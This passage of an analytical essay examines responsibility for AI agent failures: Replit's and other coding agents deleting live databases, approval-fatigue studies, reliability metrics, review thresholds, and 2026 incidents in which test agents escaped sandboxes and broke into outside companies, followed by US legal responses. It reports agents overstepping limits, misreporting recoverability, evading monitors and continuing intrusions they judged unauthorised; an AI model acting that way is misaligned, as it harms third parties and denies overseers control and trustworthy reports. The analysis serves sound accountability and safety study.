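The AI tool gave the thieves something to hijack, but they were so well prepared that they might have found another way in. The size of the loss therefore doesn't show how dangerous the tool was.

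It may seem unfair to make the victim of a crime answer for it. A shopper who loses her own money because her agent followed a planted instruction may feel foolish, but she owes nobody an explanation. She is much like Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's mugged traveller.

The exchange was looking after other people's money, so it is closer to the driver with epilepsy. Customers may fairly ask what the tool could reach, why it needed that access, who was watching it and what would have stopped it. The exchange owes them answers even if it took every reasonable precaution, and whether it also deserves blame depends on those answers. A company that gave an AI tool broad access in 2026 could hardly claim it had not been warned about hijacking.

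The bookkeeper's case is in between. The money belonged to her firm, and a forger deceived the assistant, perhaps with just a convincing invoice. She can explain why she trusted the assistant to pay overnight. If the invoice also contained a planted instruction, she may never find out unless the assistant kept a copy of what it read. She could refer that question to the firm's software supplier, but an exchange that built its own tool has no supplier to send its customers to.

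## Coding agents and the measurement of reliability

An AI agent can do serious damage even when no attacker has misled it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code in response to requests in ordinary English. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that it was to change nothing without his permission.

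### The deletion at Replit

When some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later wrote that he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) connects those warnings with another problem, the agent's creation of a database of 4,000 fictional people.

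The agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work, Fortune (2025) reported, though Lemkin had been using the service for nine days. It made a more serious error when it claimed that nobody could restore the database because every version was gone. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but notes that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The false claim about recovery may therefore have been a confident guess.

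Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. It also improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the live database. Publishing an app can still change that database's structure, but only after the user approves. SaaStr complained that users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

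Lemkin, Replit and Anthropic could each have done something to prevent the deletion or limit its harm. Lemkin could have kept his own backup and read the guide, and he had already caught the agent inventing data. He never published his full instructions, so outsiders cannot check what he asked for. But he didn't know that the test and live versions of his app shared a database. Replit knew this and could give each version its own database. Anthropic, which supplied the underlying Claude models, could make them more likely to follow instructions, but it did not decide which databases they could reach.

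A freeze that exists only as an instruction depends on the same model whose mistakes it is meant to prevent, whereas a database can block the agent's commands whatever the model does. Lemkin believed he had kept the power to stop changes, so the argument's third premise, about choosing to give up that power, does not fit him well. It fits Replit better, because the company gave the agent access to live data. Lemkin was still responsible for trusting an unfamiliar tool with that data.

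A similar accident followed in April 2026, when Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The same command erased the backups, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The cloud provider, Railway, had stored the backups with the data and required no confirmation before deleting both.

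In the other case, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to clear out a test folder containing shortcuts to the originals. It followed the shortcuts and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. This time the agent promptly reported the damage, which helps in working out what happened, but the developer had no remote backup from which to restore the files.

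### How closely developers supervise

Many coding agents ask a human for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

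Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command appeared in a permission request. They refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

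The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If human and machine errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired human adds very little as a second check.

Developers may be more careful with their own code than paid testers were in a test environment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. Its other evidence is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing.

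On 14 August Anthropic began making the classifier the default on several of its plans. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Until then, the human is on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anyone is watching. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Experienced users delegate more. In February 2026 Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The Decoder reported that experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but not when it deletes something in a few seconds, because nobody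 can interrupt it in time.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with these figures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners said they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said that they read them carefully, 20.6% that they approved by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

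Knowing about the dangers of coding agents doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without close review.

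The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also checked requests less closely, and showed no sign of making up for it with other safeguards. The pattern resembles that of the drivers who stopped watching their automated cars, though the sample was not representative.

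### Consistency, robustness and predictability

If people catch so few of an agent's mistakes, anyone leaving it alone needs to know how often it makes them. Developers usually publish an accuracy score, the share of test tasks an agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that accuracy leaves out much of what a user needs to know. They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for four properties, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics:

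| Property | What the researchers do | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Make tools fail, change data formats, reword instructions | Accuracy under each disturbance with normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | Confidence with the actual success rate; confidence in successes and in failures; an overall score for both |
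| Safety | Use an AI judge to look for broken rules | How often violations occur; how severe they are |

The formula for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in half its runs would score 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is designed to exclude accuracy, so a user needs to know the agent's accuracy as well as its consistency score.

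The robustness scores are ratios. If rewording the instructions reduces an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Scores are capped at 1, even if an agent does better under the disturbance.

Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so an agent that is 80% confident about each of ten tasks should complete about eight. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

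Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often did not do so consistently. They handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models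 have more ways of attempting a task.

The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging over many harmless runs could hide a rare disaster.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that comparisons between agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It also proposes assessing recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems, which seems sensible given how much the Replit rollback mattered.

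The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and nobody seems to have published the same metrics for their successors. Later tests cover only some aspects of reliability. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 succeeded with the classifier switched on. This is good evidence of better protection against outsiders, but little evidence about ordinary mistakes.

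### Why half is not enough

Reports on AI progress often use a 50% success rate as their standard. The research group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length at which an agent's chance of completing one falls to half. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's figures for an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 50% success on tasks of about 55 minutes but 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

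If the chance of failure per minute is constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is about one sixty-ninth (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5) of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. That would be 48 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 21 minutes for a model with a 50% length of 24 hours. The same assumption predicts 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80%, close to METR's figure, but it is not reliable far beyond the measured range.

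The 50% standard is useful for tracking progress, and an agent that meets it can be useful too if someone checks its work. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, at least one attempt succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), but all five succeed only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A developer who can test five versions of a program and discard the bad ones needs only one success, but on a live system every attempt takes effect, so all five must succeed.

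Small error rates matter in long tasks. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to succeed at 99.99% of individual steps.

Real errors are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. A mistake can also make later ones more likely. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened to models that didn't reason before answering, while the accuracy of a model that reasoned first stayed relatively stable.

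Li and colleagues also calculate how many steps an agent can take between checks. If each step succeeds with probability p when all earlier steps were correct, and the user wants every step in the stretch to be correct with probability at least τ, the maximum is ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down. With 99% success per step and a 90% target, that is 10 steps. They also call for checks before irreversible actions, because a check at step 10 cannot undo a deletion at step 4.

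As with self-driving cars, showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a user needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If one trial fails, the user needs roughly 4,750 in total.

At 40 payments a night, the wholesale firm's payment assistant would need 75 nights to complete 3,000, and someone would have to check that each one was correct. If the developer updated the model on the fiftieth night, the earlier results would become weaker evidence. The τ-bench experiment had 26 tasks with five ordinary runs each. Even if all 130 runs had succeeded and counted as independent, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.3%.

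### When to ask a human

The approval figures show that a user cannot sensibly review every action, so the user has to choose which ones to review. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the share of errors a reviewer catches, and r the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays r and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, for a total of r + p × (1 − c) × L. The review is worth its cost when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

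**p × L × c > r**

The figures below are invented, but they show both sides of the line.

| Action | Error probability | Loss | Share caught | Expected saving | Cost of review | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable in a test copy | 2% | £20 | 50% | £0.20 | £1 | No |
| Pay a £90 invoice | 1% | £90 | 80% | £0.72 | £2 | No |
| Pay an £18,000 invoice | 1% | £18,000 | 80% | £144 | £2 | Yes |
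| Delete a table from a live database | 0.1% | £50,000 | 50% | £25 | £5 | Yes |

For the payments, the threshold is £2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = £250. The firm could let the assistant pay invoices below that amount overnight and hold the rest until morning. The bookkeeper would then have seen the forged £18,000 invoice before the assistant paid it, with an assumed 80% chance of spotting the forgery, as in the table.

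Under this rule, the worse the reviewer, the fewer payments are worth reviewing. If the bookkeeper caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the line for review would rise to about £1,470. At 5% it would be £4,000, and payments between £250 and £4,000 would no longer be worth reviewing, even though they were no safer than before. It would be better to improve the review, for example by showing her the original order beside the invoice and asking her about fewer payments.

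A firm would usually apply the rule to types of action in advance, as with the payment limit. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and has proper authority. At the boundary, the agent must ask, and outside the envelope it must either refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing.

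Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits it can reserve a seat and draft a message to the traveller, but it cannot buy the ticket. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a working system.

In their version for uncertain cases, the agent must be more confident that an action is allowed when the possible harm is greater, but they give no formula for how much more. The review rule suggests one for the related question of whether the action is correct. The agent may act alone if its chance of error is no greater than r ÷ (c × L). With the payment figures above, a £250 invoice requires 99% confidence, and an £18,000 invoice requires about 99.986%, or at most one error in 7,200. The reliability of this rule depends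 on how closely the agent's confidence matches its actual accuracy.

An agent can do a task correctly without having permission to do it. If Replit's agent had made a perfect improvement to the live database during the freeze, it would still have done something it wasn't allowed to do. Steps that are allowed separately can also be forbidden together. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve other people's, but not approve a payment they drafted themselves.

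### Where the rule fails

The rule treats all losses as sums of money that average out over time. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a £10 million loss, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors. The expected saving is £50, so under the rule a £60 review is not worth its cost. A large bank might accept that reasoning, but a firm with £500,000 in reserves could not survive the loss. If its agent took the action 1,000 times a year without review, the firm would have about a 1% chance of ruin each year.

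Some losses also have no sensible price, such as the 15 years of family photographs that disappeared while Claude Cowork tidied a desktop. For irreversible actions, a firm should always require approval or prevent the agent from taking them at all. Making the actions reversible is often even better. A firm with a tested backup on a separate system can restore a deleted database in an afternoon.

When the error rate p is unknown, a cautious user can assume the highest rate that the evidence hasn't ruled out, which is about 3 ÷ n after n failure-free trials. After 300 correct payments, the bookkeeper would assume an error rate of 1% and set the limit at £250. After 3,000, she could raise it to £2,500. This method fails if future invoices differ from past ones. Ordinary payments also reveal little about how the assistant handles forged invoices.

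*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) bases the autonomy allowed for an action on its consequences, reversibility, urgency, ease of verification, and exposure to attackers. The rule can include urgency by adding the cost of delay to the cost of review, but it handles attackers badly because they look for the actions with the highest losses and the weakest checks.

Ghanem also explains why adding an AI reviewer may help less than expected. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of programs, and a second model misses 10% of dangerous mistakes in a general test. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of programs contain a dangerous mistake that the second model misses. But models trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes. If the second model misses 60% of the mistakes the first one tends to make, the figure rises to 0.6%. A reviewer's catch rate therefore has to be measured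 on the particular agent's errors. Conventional testing tools may provide a more independent check, at least for the kinds of fault they cover.

The user may also leave out losses that fall on others. A developer whose agent exposes customers' medical records might count only the lost business and conclude that reviews aren't worthwhile. The loss in the formula should include the harm to the customers. Even then, someone whose records are now public may not accept a calculation showing that a review would have cost too much.

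### What logs can show

After an accident, a user needs to show what the agent did and what people knew at the time. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, recommend traceable records of the tools an agent uses, logs that reveal tampering, and records of changes to its rules and memory. In the Replit case, these records could show which command deleted the data, what the earlier queries returned, and whether the eleven warnings came before the deletion.

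Few developers seem to keep such records. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions. Salerno and colleagues found that 67% of practitioners checked reasoning traces, logs or similar records to understand an agent's work, but people can read a trace without keeping it for an investigation.

Even a complete log cannot settle every question. Li and colleagues point out that two situations can leave identical records when the facts differ. The payment assistant's log would contain the same text whether an invoice was genuine or a perfect forgery, so a second AI reading the log could not tell which it was, and someone would have to phone the supplier. The log can show whether the assistant made that check possible, for instance by flagging the new bank account.

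When Lemkin asked what had happened, Replit's agent answered that it had "panicked". A language model can generate that word because it fits a story about a mistake, even if nothing like panic led to the commands.

Experiments give good reason to doubt a model's account of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

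The reasoning that models write out before they answer can also be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

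A model can follow a hint like that without writing anything down, but harder tasks may be different. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that models struggle to hide their reasoning when they need to write out the steps to solve a problem. A written trace is therefore probably better evidence of how an agent planned a long data migration than of why it ran one short delete command. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

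Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely rationalise an outcome from those that others can test. The claim about panic can be partly tested. Investigators could restore a copy of Lemkin's project to its state before the deletion and run the same version of the agent with the same instructions, with empty query results in some runs and normal results in others. If the agent deleted the database only after empty results, they would have found a cause, whether or not "panic" is the right word for it. They would need many runs because the agent can behave differently each time. The test would be possible only if Replit had kept the instructions, the data and the exact version of the model.

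## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and the American legal response

OpenAI had kept much of that kind of evidence when its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, which nobody had asked them to do. It had the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and the model itself. OpenAI was also the developer, deployer and user, since it had built the agents, set their tasks and run them on its own computers. In earlier cases these parties could blame each other, but OpenAI had hardly anyone else to blame.

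### What the companies reported

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped and looked for answers to the test. Most of the damage came from copies of a research model that the company never meant to release. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained credentials and some private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

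OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot. It acknowledged that it had run the tests without the safeguards its customers get, and that it had reacted too slowly to early signs. In late May, about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, one of its teams had noticed them reaching the internet without permission.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations since April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems, one of them at a security company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without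 internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during testing, "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Meta did not name the company. It attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which was testing the model for Meta. Irregular confirmed that this was the problem Anthropic had described and said it had involved no sophisticated attack (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*).

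More cases have since become public. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties, and Dickinson Wright lists an Australian government website with health information among the targets. Independent researchers attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software, to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it was investigating.

The argument's third premise, about choosing to give up the chance to stop each action, fits these companies better than it fit the driver in Tempe or Jason Lemkin at Replit. The companies decided to let the agents run without anyone approving each step because they believed the closed environment made this safe. The colonel had similarly relied on ten kilometres of empty road, but her drones stayed inside their limits, while the companies' agents went beyond theirs.

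The companies could also explain far more than most of the people in the earlier cases. OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own reports. But the victims depended on the companies to tell them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not searched its records.

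Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it thought many factors had contributed. This resembles Kiener's idea of taking answerability, since Anthropic came forward without waiting to settle how much of the fault was Irregular's. It promised fixes but did not admit that it owed anyone money. Meta's statement put more emphasis on Irregular. Irregular may have made the mistake, but Meta chose the contractor and supplied the model, so the company the model attacked could still expect an answer from Meta.

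### What a negligence claim must prove

The most likely basis for a lawsuit over such an intrusion is negligence, which does not require proof that the developer wanted the agent to break in. According to a discussion among legal and technical experts reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), the claimant generally has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

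Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI. If Hugging Face did sue, OpenAI's own account would help it prove a lack of reasonable care. OpenAI already had software for monitoring what its agents wrote as they reasoned, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But its lawyers could question whether the version available in July would have done as well.

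Causation is harder to prove, because an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation on 5 July, after agents had disrupted an internal service. The team fixed what it found, and the tests resumed. The people in charge did not realise that the agents had been communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of it in May. A claimant would have to persuade the court that one more alert would have led to a different decision.

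The type of injury could also be a problem. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a company whose only loss was what it paid its engineers to investigate and change passwords might recover little.

A defendant's best answer may be that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This defence gets weaker with every published incident, because a careful company should then expect a higher chance of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. His formula is close to the rule for when to ask a human to review an agent's action. Suppose monitoring a series of tests costs $50,000 and would stop 80% of intrusions, and an intrusion would cost outsiders $10 million. If a careful company would have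 put the chance of an intrusion at 1 in 1,000, monitoring prevents an expected loss of $8,000, and leaving it out looks reasonable. If the company should have known the chance was nearer 1 in 100, the expected saving is $80,000, and leaving it out looks careless.

Juries rarely make such calculations, but they do ask what a careful company would have known. In April 2026 a developer could plausibly say that it had never heard of a test in which a model attacked a real company by mistake. By mid-August three of the best-known developers had announced such attacks. The next developer to have this kind of accident cannot call it unforeseeable merely because its agent used a new method, since generally only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. OpenAI's own staff had already warned it in May.

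A company that publishes a frank account may supply evidence against itself. American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. That protection may not cover a company's description of the warnings it missed.

### Hacking without a hacker

A person who did what these agents did could go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under the act, but it covers only intentional access. In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as its user's tool. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have accessed Hugging Face, since its agents had no other user, but that would not show that it did so intentionally.

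OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack only practice targets. But some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and that this was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. If employees had written such notes, a court could usually have attributed their intent to the company. With a program, a court would have to decide whether its written reasoning amounts to intent. According to Cyprus Mail, several law firms have told clients that no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

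If the Claude models' reasoning determined whether Anthropic had the intent that the statute requires, the results could be odd. The company might be guilty of Opus 4.7's intrusion but not of Mythos 5's, although its staff had made the same mistake in both. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its harmful code would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded, incorrectly, that it was in a simulation. A human defendant with that belief might well lack the required intent. Opus 4.7's reasoning correctly identified its target as real, and the model continued anyway.

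Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that hacking law may not cover some intrusions by AI agents because lawmakers wrote its intent standard for human perpetrators (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). The law of war has a similar difficulty with drones, since commanders share liability for crimes that other people commit and a drone cannot commit a crime.

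Two lawsuits take other approaches. In one, a nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. Focusing on future conduct helps the group because OpenAI can no longer say it does not know what its agents might do. But a company can know that its agents might break into systems without intending them to.

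Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, the state relies on the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can focus on the company's conduct and public statements. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, which is much more than any single victim would be likely to win.

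### California bars one defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Because the rule covers users as well as developers, the wholesale firm with the payment assistant could not use this defence in California either.

AB 316 does not limit other defences. A defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant must still prove every part of the claim.

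Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a parcel company's booking system for two days, costing the company $90,000. The developer had paid outside experts to check the test environment, monitored the agent throughout and stopped it within ten minutes. The agent got out through a fault that no expert knew about. The developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that it took every reasonable precaution. If the jury agrees, a negligence claim fails and the parcel company gets nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the $90,000 however careful it had been.

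Now suppose an alarm had sounded an hour earlier and the developer's staff had ignored it. The parcel company would probably win, but the developer could still point out that the company had never changed the default password on its booking system. If the jury put 20% of the fault on the parcel company, the award would fall to $72,000. AB 316 does not affect that calculation.

The statute addresses half of Matthias's objection, which rested on a lack of both control and foresight. A defendant in California can no longer use the machine's independence itself as a defense, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Because the two arguments are similar, defendants will probably try to present the first as the second. A judge could insist on evidence about what the developer tested, what it found and what other developers already knew. The defendant would then at least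 have to give the kind of account that victims want.

### Senators and a "morally binding" promise

On 30 September 2026, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued that agents are products and that their makers should pay for the damage they do. The day before, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

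Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to monitor them. If he is right, a rule requiring a person to approve each step would in effect forbid many uses of agents. Developers would still have to decide whether to start an agent, what it can access, which system monitors it and who receives the alerts.

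OpenAI's new procedure shows what such supervision might involve. Its monitoring software now sends the most severe alerts straight to researchers and engineers, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would probably have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but it would not have stopped the coding agent that deleted a developer's live files in under two minutes. Fast, irreversible actions therefore need automatic barriers.

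Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked Congress to require that independent researchers work inside AI companies and that developers keep agents' reasoning readable. Both measures would help investigators after an accident and make courts less dependent on the defendant's account.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator liable under the federal hacking law for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders.

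The test for operators makes more sense if it asks whether a person deployed the agent recklessly, rather than whether the agent itself was reckless. Hawley described it that way in an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a program with nothing at stake. On Hawley's reading, the bookkeeper would probably not be liable if a payment assistant unexpectedly broke into a supplier's website, but someone who had already seen it do so twice and left it running probably would be.

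The test for developers largely removes the difficulty of proving intent, because prosecutors would have to show only that the company knew or had "reason to know" what its agent could do, not that it wanted or expected an attack. A developer that is testing a model's hacking skills would find it hard to deny knowing that the model may have some, and a developer could not protect itself by never running the tests. The trial would then be mostly about whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence case.

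But a case under the bill could end in prison, whereas a negligence case ends in a payment. Participants in the discussion that Keith reports warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its agent did something unlawful. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, though for some offences recklessness is enough. The bill requires fault, so Kiener's objection to punishing people who did nothing wrong does not apply. Imprisoning an executive for safeguards that a jury later considers inadequate is still severe, particularly while nobody has settled what adequate safeguards are.

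The threat of prison could also give a company's managers a reason not to look for intrusions, or to have lawyers control what the company writes down. Anthropic found its three cases by searching for them, when at least two of the victims had noticed nothing. A duty to report incidents, with a penalty for concealing them, would reduce this problem. Painter asked for more public disclosure at the hearing, and Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, questioned the witnesses about incident reporting.

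Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee objected instead that regulation could let China get ahead. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about the technology but insisted that the United States must keep innovating. Liability does take money and time, but insecure testing can also slow a company down, as it did when OpenAI delayed its own training runs after the July incident.

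Dickinson Wright describes businesses that buy agents as stuck between the bill and their contracts with developers. They could be liable as operators under the bill, while the contracts make them responsible for the output and cap what they can recover.

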